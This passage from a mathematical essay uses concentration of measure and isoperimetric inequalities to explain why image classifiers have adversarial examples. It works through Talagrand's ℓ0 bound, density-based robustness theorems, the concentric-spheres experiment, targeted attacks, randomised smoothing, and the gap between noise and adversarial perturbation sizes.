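(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ∞ distance, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length 1, this sum is 1 when all the weight is on one pixel and √n when the weight is spread equally across all n pixels.

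If Euclidean distance is divided by √n, the ε-neighbourhood of the diagonal half-cube has volume about Φ(√(12n)·ε). At ε = 8/255, this is about 99.9% of the cube when n = 784 and all but about a billionth of it when n = 3,072. Covering 99% of the cube takes a change of about 6 brightness steps per pixel when n = 784, about 3 when n = 3,072, and less than half a step for 224 × 224 colour images.

Random directions behave much like the diagonal. The absolute weights of a random unit vector add up to about 0.80√n. A cut perpendicular to such a vector through the centre of the 784-dimensional cube divides it in half, and the points within 8/255 per pixel of one half fill about 99.2% of the cube. Among flat cuts, the neighbourhood grows slowly only when most of the weight is on a few pixels.

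The slow-growing sets can also be hard to find. Prescott and colleagues showed that in Gaussian space, for every ℓp distance with p > 2, a half-space perpendicular to a coordinate axis has the smallest neighbourhood of any set with the same probability. They then drew 30,000 points from a 784-dimensional Gaussian and searched for slow-growing sets that fill half the space. When each coordinate can change by up to 1, the smallest possible neighbourhood fills 84.13% of the space. Their search over half-spaces found a set whose neighbourhood held 84.18% of the points, while an earlier method that built sets from rectangular boxes found only sets whose neighbourhoods contained every point.

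### Number of pixels changed

An adversary who changes few pixels can hide the changes. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a network labels as a traffic light after either an ℓ∞ perturbation or a sparse one. The ℓ∞ perturbation leaves visible marks in the smooth sky, while the sparse one is hidden in the grass.

Comparing norms doesn't work for ℓ0. A very short ℓ2 step may change all n pixels slightly, and its ℓ0 size is then n. A bound for ℓ0 needs a different proof, which Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, gives in about a page. For any set A in the cube, the volume outside its ℓ0 neighbourhood A_ε is at most

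e^(−ε²/n)/vol(A).

If A fills half the cube, at most a fraction 2e^(−ε²/n) of the cube is more than ε coordinate changes away from A. This bound falls to 1% at ε = 2.30√n. With 784 coordinates, changing about 65 of them is enough to reach A from 99% of the cube. With 3,072 coordinates the number is about 128, and with 150,528 it is about 893.

**The exponential moment.** Let f(x) be the number of coordinates of x that must change to reach A. The main step is to show that for every t > 0,

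∫ e^(t·f(x)) dx ≤ c(t)^n/vol(A), where c(t) = ½ + (e^t + e^(−t))/4.

The exponential gives heavy weight to points far from A, so a bound on the integral limits how many such points there can be.

**A fact about one coordinate.** Let g be a function on [0,1] with values between 0 and 1. Then

∫ min(e^t, 1/g) · ∫ g ≤ c(t).

Replacing g with e^(−t) wherever g is smaller leaves the first integral unchanged and does not decrease the second, so we may assume g is at least e^(−t). On the interval from e^(−t) to 1, the convex function 1/g lies below its chord, which is 1 + e^t − e^t·g. If m is the integral of g, the product of the two integrals is therefore at most m(1 + e^t − e^t·m). The maximum of this quadratic is (1 + e^t)²/(4e^t), which equals c(t).

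When n = 1, f is 0 on A and 1 elsewhere, and taking g to be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere gives the moment bound.

**Slicing.** Suppose the moment bound holds in n dimensions, and let A be a set in n + 1 dimensions. For each value ω of the last coordinate, let A(ω) be the slice of A at that height, viewed as a set in the n-dimensional cube. Let B be the union of all the slices. An adversary at the point (z, ω) has two ways to reach A:

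- keep the last coordinate and move z into the slice A(ω);
- change the last coordinate, at a cost of 1, and move z into B.

The second route works because every point of B belongs to some slice, and the adversary can set the last coordinate to the height of that slice. Applying the moment bound to A(ω) and to B shows that the integral of e^(t·f) over z is at most

c(t)^n · min(1/vol(A(ω)), e^t/vol(B)).

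Let g(ω) = vol(A(ω))/vol(B), which is at most 1. The expression becomes c(t)^n/vol(B) times min(1/g(ω), e^t). Integrating over ω and using the one-coordinate fact gives at most c(t)^(n+1)/(vol(B)·∫g). The volumes of the slices integrate to the volume of A, so vol(B)·∫g = vol(A), which completes the induction.

**Markov's inequality.** The function c(t) equals cosh²(t/2), which is at most e^(t²/4). The integral of e^(t·f) is therefore at most e^(nt²/4)/vol(A). Wherever f is at least ε, the integrand is at least e^(tε), so the volume of that part of the cube is at most

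e^(−tε + nt²/4)/vol(A).

The exponent is smallest at t = 2ε/n, where it equals −ε²/n. This proves the bound.

**A better constant.** The same induction works with vol(A) replaced by vol(A)^α for any α > 0, and the factor e^(nt²/4) then becomes e^(nt²(1+1/α)/8). Choosing the best t and α gives

exp(−(2/n)·(ε − √(n·ln(1/vol(A))/2))²),

provided that ε exceeds the square root. The coefficient of ε² doubles, but the distance shifts by 0.59√n when A fills half the cube. At the 99% level the gain is modest, from 65 coordinates to 59 when n = 784. Talagrand notes that this is exactly the best bound others had obtained by an older method based on martingales.

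### How sharp the ℓ0 bound is

The sets that grow slowly in ℓ∞ distance can be easy to reach in ℓ0 distance. Changing one pixel is enough to reach the half-cube x₁ ≤ 1/2 from any point. In 784 dimensions, blackening the 20 or so brightest pixels is enough to reach the diagonal half-cube from 99% of the cube.

A harder set to reach is the set of images in which at most half the pixels are brighter than 1/2. The number of bright pixels in a random image has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and changing one pixel lowers that number by at most one. The images that cannot reach the set within ε pixel changes therefore have volume about 1 − Φ(2ε/√n). Reaching the set from 99% of the cube takes about 1.16√n changes, or 33 when n = 784. For that dimension, the smallest number of changes that is enough to reach every set of volume one half from 99% of the cube lies between 33 and 59.

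This example reduces each pixel to one bit, and the exact answer is known for strings of n random bits. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that the strings within a given number of flips of a fixed string have the smallest neighbourhood of any set of the same size. Diochnos and colleagues applied this result to a classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings. An adversary can raise the error to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n. Talagrand's sharper bound for the cube gives 3.03√n changes to go from 1% to 99%.

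In a product space, each coordinate is an independent random choice from some set. Talagrand asked whether, for sets that fill at least half the space, the bound K·e^(−2ε²/n) holds in every product space with some constant K, as it does for fair coin flips. The bound he proved holds in all product spaces, because his proof doesn't require brightness to be uniform or coordinates to be numbers. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to show that when an input consists of n independent blocks, changing on the order of √n of them is enough to mislead any classifier with a constant error rate.

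A block can be a whole colour pixel, with its red, green and blue values, so a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 coordinates. Reaching a set of volume one half from 99% of the cube then takes changes to about 74 pixels, or about 516 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

### The distances compared

The table gives the distance at which each bound guarantees that the neighbourhood of a set of volume one half covers 99% of the cube. It also gives that distance as a fraction of the cube's diameter. The second ℓ1 row uses the normal approximation for large n.

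| Distance | Volume outside A_ε is at most | Diameter | ε for 99% | Ratio, n = 784 | Ratio, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, from the ℓ2 theorem | 1 − Φ(2.51ε/√n) | n | 0.93√n | 3.3% | 0.24% |
| ℓ1, from diagonal cuts | 1 − Φ(3.46ε/√n) | n | 0.67√n | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| ℓ2 | 1 − Φ(2.51ε) | √n | 0.93 | 3.3% | 0.24% |
| ℓ∞, from the ℓ2 theorem | 1 − Φ(2.51ε) | 1 | 0.93 | 93% | 93% |
| ℓ∞, from the lowest growth rates | ½ − ε, for ε up to ¼ | 1 | 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
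| ℓ0 | 2e^(−ε²/n) | n | 2.30√n | 8.2% | 0.59% |

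## From a neighbourhood bound to a statement about adversarial examples

The bounds so far concern the volumes of sets, but a statement about adversarial examples also depends on where the images lie or where the classifier errs. Shafahi and colleagues assume that a class of images is not too concentrated, and show that most of its images lie close to another decision region. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if a classifier makes a few mistakes, most inputs lie close to a misclassified one.

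### The density bound and the first theorem

Suppose the images of class c are random points of the cube with probability density ρ_c. The density bound U_c is the largest value of ρ_c. Since the uniform density on the cube is 1, U_c is the ratio of the class's highest density to that of uniform noise. A class spread evenly over a set of volume v has U_c = 1/v. U_c is never below 1, because every density averages 1 over the cube.

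The density bound converts volumes into probabilities: a set of volume v contains at most U_c·v of the class's probability. This gives the first theorem. Take any classifier whose decision region R for class c fills at most half the cube, and draw x at random from class c. With probability at least

1 − ½·U_c·e^(−πε²),

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within distance ε of x has a label other than c.

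To prove this, recall that the safe points of R are those outside the ε-neighbourhood of its complement. The complement fills at least half the cube, so by the cube theorem (with the exponent corrected) the safe points have volume at most ½·e^(−πε²). A point drawn from class c is one of them with probability at most U_c times that volume, and subtracting this bound from 1 gives the theorem.

Only the volume bound depends on the space and the distance. If we replace it with Talagrand's bound for ℓ0, the guarantee becomes 1 − 2U_c·e^(−ε²/n). For the unit ball, the guarantee is 1 − ½·U_c·e^(−(n+2)ε²/2), where U_c now compares the class with the uniform density on the ball.

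The theorem's bound covers points that are either mislabelled or vulnerable, so a classifier that is always wrong satisfies it trivially. If the bound guarantees that at least 77% of the class is mislabelled or vulnerable, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the class, then at least 72% is correctly labelled but vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues summarise the result on a web page that gives the bound as 1 − U_c·e^(−πε²)/(2π), which has the correct exponent but omits ε from the denominator. This version is valid for ε ≥ 1 but fails for small ε. At ε = 0.1, it implies that at most 15% of a uniform class is safe, but the half-cube classifier leaves 40% safe.

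### Where the guarantee runs out

At ε = 0.5, the volume of the safe points is at most ½·e^(−π/4) ≈ 0.228, so the theorem guarantees that at least 77% of a class spread evenly over the cube is mislabelled or vulnerable. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U_c is 2 and the guarantee falls to 54%. Once U_c exceeds about 4.4, the theorem guarantees nothing. Using the exact normal tail, 0.105, instead of the exponential bound raises this threshold to 9.5.

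A sharper proof could not raise the threshold much further. Suppose the boundary of the cosine set divides the cube in two, with one class spread evenly over the points on one side that are more than 0.5 from the other side, and a second class spread likewise on the other side. For large n, each class has a density bound of about 17. A classifier that labels images by side labels every image correctly, and no perturbation of length 0.5 changes any label. Therefore, no proof that uses only U_c can guarantee that adversarial examples exist for ε = 0.5 once U_c reaches about 17.

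At larger distances the theorem tolerates much denser classes. It guarantees that 99% of a class is mislabelled or vulnerable once

ε ≥ √(ln(50·U_c)/π).

This distance is 1.12 for a uniform class and 2.38 for a class with U_c equal to one million. Raising U_c to 10^100 increases it only to 8.6. But in high dimension, a class can easily exceed that density. If every pixel's values lie within half of its range, U_c is at least 2^n, which is about 10^236 for 784 pixels.

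If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest making it finite by adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, which thickens the surface, and then perturbing the noisy images. If the noise in each of 784 pixels is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the noisy images stay inside the cube, then U_c is only guaranteed to be at most 5^784. With that value, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches 20, in a cube whose diameter is 28.

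Small decision regions give a stronger result. If R has volume f, the complement has volume 1 − f, and the full cube theorem bounds the probability of a safe point by

U_c·(1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + √(2π)·ε)).

With ε = 0.5, this guarantee is non-trivial for U_c up to about 140,000 when f = 1/1000, but only up to 9.5 when f = 1/2. The stronger bound does not apply to a classifier that assigns the class a larger region, so a result for all classifiers has to use f = 1/2.

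### A guarantee of at least one vulnerable point

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that uses only the volume of the class's support (the set of points where ρ_c is positive) rather than U_c. If the region R fills less than half the cube and the support has volume at least ½·e^(−πε²), then some point of the support lies within ε of a point that the classifier does not label c.

The proof grows the support instead of the complement of R. Let the support have volume Φ(−t) for some t > 0. By the cube theorem, its ε-neighbourhood fills at least half the cube once √(2π)·ε ≥ t. Since Φ(−t) ≤ ½·e^(−t²/2), the condition on the volume ensures this. A set that fills at least half the cube cannot fit inside R, so the neighbourhood contains a point with another label. (If the support already fills half the cube, no growth is needed.)

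For a class whose support fills one millionth of the cube, ε = 2.04 is enough, and inverting Φ exactly lowers this to 1.90. The corresponding ℓ0 result requires changing about 90 of 784 pixels.

The result does not determine how common vulnerable points are. A class could have all but a millionth of its probability in a tiny box, with the remaining millionth spread over the whole cube. Its support is then the whole cube, so the theorem applies at every ε, but the vulnerable points may all belong to that millionth.

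Shafahi and colleagues note that at ε = √n the condition holds, for large n, whenever the support contains a cube with sides of about 0.043. But √n is the diameter of the unit cube, so at that distance an adversary can turn any image into any other. If the support is a cube with sides of 1/2, the theorem requires ε ≈ 0.47√n, nearly half the unit cube's diameter.

### Growing an error region

The second argument concerns the error region E, where the classifier's label differs from the true one. Inputs follow some distribution μ with concentration function α. Mahloujifar and colleagues define the adversarial risk at distance ε as μ(E_ε), the probability that a random input lies within ε of an error. They apply Ledoux's two-step argument for small sets to E. If μ(E) > α(ε₁), then

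- μ(E_ε) > 1/2 for ε = ε₁;
- μ(E_ε) ≥ 1 − α(ε₂) for ε = ε₁ + ε₂.

When inputs are uniform on the cube, the Gaussian formula Φ(a + √(2π)·ε) gives the growth in one step. The table compares it with the two-step argument, using ½·e^(−πε²) as the bound on α.

| Volume of the error region | ε to reach half the cube, direct | ε to reach 99%, direct | ε to reach 99%, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.44 | 1.83 |
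| 1% | 0.93 | 1.86 | 2.23 |
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| 0.0001% | 1.90 | 2.82 | 3.16 |

The theorem guarantees that half the cube lies within a certain distance of an error, and reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles that distance. The direct formula gives shorter distances, but the two-step argument works in any space with a known bound on α, even if the isoperimetric inequality there is unknown.

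Mahloujifar and colleagues also bound the average distance from a random input to the nearest error. This average equals the integral of 1 − μ(E_z) over all distances z ≥ 0. Inserting the direct formula into this integral shows that the average is at most 0.93 for an error region of volume 1%.

One of their corollaries contains a slip. For spaces where α(ε) ≤ k₁·e^(−kε²), the two steps have lengths √(ln(k₁/μ(E))/k) and √(ln(k₁/δ)/k), where δ is the share that may remain outside. The proof adds these two square roots, but the statement puts both terms under a single square root, which gives a smaller distance. Gaussian space, where k₁ and k are both 1/2, is a counterexample. The printed condition implies that expanding a 1% error region by a distance of 3.96 covers 99% of the space, but if the region is a half-space, the expansion covers only 95%.

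In the table, "1%" means 1% of all points in the cube, nearly all of which look like static. The density bound relates this volume to an error rate measured on photographs. If the density of the photographs never exceeds U, a classifier that mislabels a share e of them has an error region of volume at least e/U. If expanding this region by some distance leaves out a volume of at most δ/U, all but a share δ of the photographs lie within that distance of an error. With U = 100 and e = δ = 1%, the required distance is 2.97 instead of 1.86.

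### The concentric-spheres experiment

An early experiment used data with a known distribution to test how a network's error rate relates to the distance from an input to the nearest error. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), a revised version of *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with radius 1.3. Each input was equally likely to come from either sphere and was drawn uniformly from its surface.

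The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors by taking gradient steps that increased the network's loss. After every step they moved the point back onto its own sphere, so its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

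The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere explains how both results can hold. Among error sets of a given measure, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. For an error rate e on the inner sphere, this distance is about Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in 10 million limits the average distance to at most about 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks, covering three architectures and five training-set sizes, with four runs of each combination. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the limit. They note that finding the nearest error is computationally hard in general, so the measured distances may be somewhat too large.

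One architecture, which squared the output of each hidden unit, showed that the errors were avoidable. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the z_i are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient α_i lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

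With one million training points, the same architecture again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The count is 325 of 500 in the paper's text and 394 in a caption.) At a random point of the inner sphere, every z_i² is around 1/500, so the sum on the left is close to the average coefficient, which can be correct even when most individual coefficients are out of range. An adversary can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, where the network classifies points on the inner sphere as outer.

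The same limit does not explain errors on real images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so an error rate of about 1% does not by itself force errors to be that close to the digits.

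### Attacks aimed at a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the adversary wants a particular wrong label, such as "traffic light" for an ox. The decision region for that label may be small, so reaching it is the same geometric problem as reaching a small error region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same two-step argument to extend the first theorem to this case.

Every decision region is assumed to have volume at least V₀, where V₀ does not depend on n. For a fixed target label j and a point x drawn from another class i, the region for j lies within distance ε + ε₀ of x with probability at least 1 − U_i·e^(−πε²), where ε₀ is any number above √(ln(1/V₀)/π). Expanding the region for j by ε₀ makes it cover at least half the cube, and expanding it by a further ε makes it cover nearly all of it.

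If V₀ is 1/10, the extra distance is 0.86, and if V₀ is 1/1000 it is 1.48. The direct Gaussian formula reduces these to 0.51 and 1.23.

The theorem in the paper uses the mean squared perturbation γ = ε²/n. For fixed γ, ε grows like √n while ε₀ stays constant, so the ratio of the extra distance needed to choose the label to the untargeted distance shrinks to zero as n grows. This ratio can still be large at moderate n. For example, with γ = 10⁻⁴ (an average change of about 2.5 brightness steps per value), V₀ = 1/10 and the direct formula, a targeted attack needs 2.8 times the untargeted distance when n = 784, but only 1.13 times when n = 150,528.

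The assumption about V₀ is doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the average region has a fixed volume when the number of classes is fixed, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible share of the cube. But a fixed average does not prevent the smallest region from being tiny, and accuracy only requires each region to contain the images of its class, which may occupy very little volume. A classifier could assign nearly all the static to one label and still be accurate on photographs. If the smallest region has volume e^(−λn) for a fixed λ > 0, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label is about √(λn/π). This grows as fast as ε, so it never becomes negligible relative to ε.

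Targeted attacks still succeed in practice. In tests on three image datasets, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of source and target classes for which an attack was infeasible. The perturbations needed, measured by γ, became smaller as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

### When the true label changes too

The first theorem applies to every way of dividing the cube, including the correct one. Suppose a perfect classifier sorts images by whether they are brighter or darker than average. Under the theorem, a dark image near a bright one counts as an adversarial example, even though the classifier labels both correctly.

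The theorem also applies to a person who labels every point of the cube, using "none of these" for static, provided that class c fills at most half the cube under this labelling. If the theorem guarantees that 60% of a class is mislabelled or vulnerable at some distance, the guarantee holds for the person's labels too. The theorem therefore cannot show that networks are less robust than people.

Conversely, if a person labels every image of a class correctly, and no perturbation of length 1 changes any of these labels, then U_c must be at least 1/0.0061 ≈ 164. At that density, the theorem guarantees nothing about the effect of perturbations of length 1 on any classifier.

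The second argument avoids this problem because every point of the error region is a real mistake. It therefore gives no information about a classifier without errors. Diochnos and colleagues define such a classifier's distance to the nearest error as infinite. The argument also requires a true label at every point of the cube. In digit recognition, for example, static fills nearly all of the cube's volume, but it is unclear what its true label would be.

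### A "don't know" label

An ordinary classifier has to assign one of its class labels to every image, even random static. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with a "don't know" option could leave most of the cube unlabelled, making the regions for actual classes very small. The growth argument would then not guarantee that one class region lies close to another.

*Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) describes a way to train such a classifier on digits by adding examples of an extra "null" class. Some of these examples are images of uniform noise, which cover the cube broadly but sparsely. Others are averages of two images of different digits. Each average lies halfway between its two images, so labelling it "null" encourages the network to put a gap between the two digits' regions.

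Shafahi and colleagues point out that an adversary can still push images into the "don't know" region. Tight class regions make this easier. Suppose a class is spread evenly over its own decision region, which fills a thousandth of the cube. Then U_c is 1,000, and by the bound for small regions, at most 0.7% of the class is safe at ε = 0.5. An adversary could therefore make the classifier fail to recognise nearly any image in the class with a perturbation of that length, although the classifier might never mistake the image for another class. Whether this counts as a successful attack on a spam filter or a face-recognition gate depends on what happens to inputs that the system declines to label.

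### Finding the nearby point

Both theorems guarantee that a nearby point exists but give no method for finding it. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of computing such a point could protect a classifier in practice, for example if the classifier's output is locally flat and gives the adversary no direction to follow.

For some distributions, researchers have ruled out this kind of protection. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found polynomial-time attacks for inputs whose coordinates are independent. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, matched the existence bound for ℓ0 up to a constant factor. Their algorithm reaches a target set of probability p from all but a fraction δ of inputs by changing on the order of √(n·ln(1/(pδ))) coordinates. It runs in time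 polynomial in n, 1/p and 1/δ.

The algorithm needs only random samples of inputs and a way to check whether a point belongs to the target set. It goes through the coordinates in order and decides whether to change each one based on how much the change would multiply the chance of ending in the target set, given the values already fixed.

Etesami and colleagues proved that any method that chooses all its test points in advance needs exponentially many of them. An efficient method must also test points far from the original input, even though the point it returns is close.

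An adversary who only wants to change the classifier's answer can check membership just by querying the classifier. One who wants to reach the error region also needs the true label of each test point.

These attacks rely on independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent. Outside that setting, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) considers classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find.

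Computational hardness can also prevent a defender from finding a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a classifier robust to perturbations about as large as the inputs. Learning the task is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, so failing to train a robust classifier does not prove that none exists.

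## Random noise and adversarial perturbations around a single image

The first theorem about adversarial examples requires a density bound for a class of images, and nobody knows the density of photographs. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying isoperimetry to random noise added to a single image. They choose the noise, so they know its distribution exactly and don't have to assume anything about how photographs are distributed.

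### How close a noisy copy is to an error

Take an image the classifier labels correctly, and add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. Assume the noise never changes the true label, so the classifier makes an error whenever it labels a noisy copy differently from the original.

Suppose a fraction p of the noisy copies are errors. By the projection argument for the ball, the neighbourhood of these errors grows at least as fast as that of a spherical cap of measure p. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most the distance at which the cap grows into a half-sphere. For large n, this bound is about |Φ⁻¹(p)|·r/√n.

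For a 32 × 32 colour image, n = 3,072 and √n ≈ 55.4. If p = 1%, then |Φ⁻¹(p)| ≈ 2.33, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most about 0.042r. The noise has length close to r, since half the ball's volume lies beyond 0.9997r. A perturbation about 24 times shorter than the noise is therefore enough to cause an error in half the noisy copies.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds the median distance by σ·|Φ⁻¹(p)|. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the bound is 0.23, while the noise has a typical length of σ√n ≈ 5.54, again about 24 times as large.

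Noise can push brightness values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them back into range never increases the distance between two images, so the bound also holds for clipped copies.

### An outer shell of errors

The bound applies to noisy copies, but an adversary usually starts from the clean image. Suppose the errors occupy the outermost 1% of the ball's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, this shell begins at 0.999997r from the centre, and 99% of the noisy copies lie within 0.0015r of the shell. The clean image is at the centre, almost r away from the nearest error.

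No set that holds 1% of the ball can lie farther from the centre than this shell. So the error rate in noise alone hardly limits how robust the classifier can be at the clean image.

Randomised smoothing is a defence that labels an image by a majority vote over noisy copies. It also gives a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the label. The standard calculation of this radius uses only the winning label's share of the votes, so it has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors. For Gaussian noise that arrangement is a half-space, and the certified radius then does not grow with n. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a general result that, for continuous noise symmetric about the image, the radius is less than 5/√n times a quantile of the noise length.

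Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a larger radius when the errors resemble an outer shell. They assume that the classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the noise vectors, the shortest ones. For large enough n, a suitable choice of noise then gives a certified radius of at least 0.02σ√n. In their tests, a well-trained ImageNet classifier appeared to meet this assumption for a significant portion of images, although sampling can miss rare errors.

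### What a nearly flat boundary adds

If the boundary between correct labels and errors is flat, the conclusion carries over to the clean image. Noise of length r moves an image by only about r/√n in any fixed direction, because the noise is spread over all n directions. If 1% of the noisy copies cross a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary is about 0.042r from the clean image.

The boundary need not be perfectly flat. Let d be the distance from the clean image to the nearest boundary point. Suppose that a ball of radius R, much larger than r, touches the boundary at that point and otherwise lies inside the correctly labelled region. Over a distance r, the surface of this large ball bends away from a flat plane by about r²/(2R). A noisy copy can leave the large ball only if the noise moves it towards the boundary by at least about d − r²/(2R). Only 1% of the copies move more than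 0.042r in that direction, so

d ≤ 0.042r + r²/(2R), approximately.

With R = 100r, the clean image is at most about 0.047r from an error. The estimate does not apply to the shell example, because the correctly labelled region there is a ball of radius just under r and no larger ball fits inside it.

### The ratio of random to adversarial perturbation size

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the ratio of random to adversarial perturbation size grows like √n for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. They measured robustness to noise by the largest radius at which at most a fraction p of random perturbations change the label. For p = 1%, their theorem puts this radius between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times the distance to the boundary. The normal approximation gives 0.43√n.

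They also trained support vector machines, which are classifiers fitted to leave a wide gap between classes, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. Each image was scaled to length 1. For the linear version, the average adversarial perturbation had length 0.08 and the average random one 0.97, a ratio of 12. The normal approximation also gives 12 for 784 pixels. Two versions with curved boundaries had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5.

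Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries and to an adversary who can only use perturbations from a random m-dimensional subspace. The predicted perturbation is √(n/m) times longer than the unrestricted one. Setting m = 1 gives a single random direction and the ratio √n. The theorem requires balls to fit on both sides of the boundary at every point, with a radius of at least 5n/m times the distance from the image to the boundary. (A further factor in this condition is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds, but can be very large when m = 1.)

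The researchers tested the prediction on four neural networks, using 1,000 images for each. The datasets were MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes). For subspaces with between 1/4 and 1/100 of the dimensions, the average perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. An adversary confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needed perturbations only 10 to 11 times as long as those of an unrestricted adversary.

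These measurements support the √(n/m) rule but do not directly test m = 1. They are also only indirect evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. The researchers plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost straight except where three classes met, but did not measure curvature in all n dimensions.

### Errors in noise and errors near the clean image

Ford and colleagues tested whether the error rate in noise predicts how close the nearest error is to a clean image. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for a nearby error by taking repeated gradient steps from the clean image, up to a distance of 1. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error should be at distance 2.33σ.

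The tests covered ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarially perturbed images (adversarial training). For most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

The prediction can be rough for a single image, as one ImageNet photograph of a panda shows. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, but a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

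Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric bound by searching for errors from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. In all five networks they studied, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error found was close to the upper bound, so errors could be much farther away only if the error rate in noise were lower. Even with σ = 0.6, the bound allows a median distance of more than 5 only if that rate is below 10⁻¹⁵. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 still mislabelled 22.5% of test images when the same noise was added.

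A network trained adversarially on MNIST was an exception to the pattern. It was more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations of clean digits, but less accurate in noise, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9% at σ = 0.3. It had apparently learned to threshold the pixels, rounding each one towards black or white. Small changes then have little effect, but larger noise can push many pixels across the threshold. As in the shell example, errors can be common in noise and still be far from the clean image.

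### Networks that withstand random noise

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied how often random noise reveals an adversarial weakness. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three datasets and also tested two existing ImageNet networks. For each correctly labelled image, they perturbed it along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 lengths up to 5, and recorded the shortest length that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length.

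The table shows results on test images. The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images that the network mislabeled under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. The first three rows show medians over pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Vulnerable to the gradient attack | Random, 2 times the length | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
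| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues explain the rarity of random errors with a theorem about flat boundaries. If the boundary is at distance ε, a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

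½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and δ = 10ε, this is about 1 in 10 million. Testing 2,000 perturbations per image would then reveal an error for at most about one image in 5,000, but the experiment revealed errors for 40.6% of vulnerable images. The networks withstood noise far better than they did the attack, but much worse than the theorem predicts if ε is the length of the attack.

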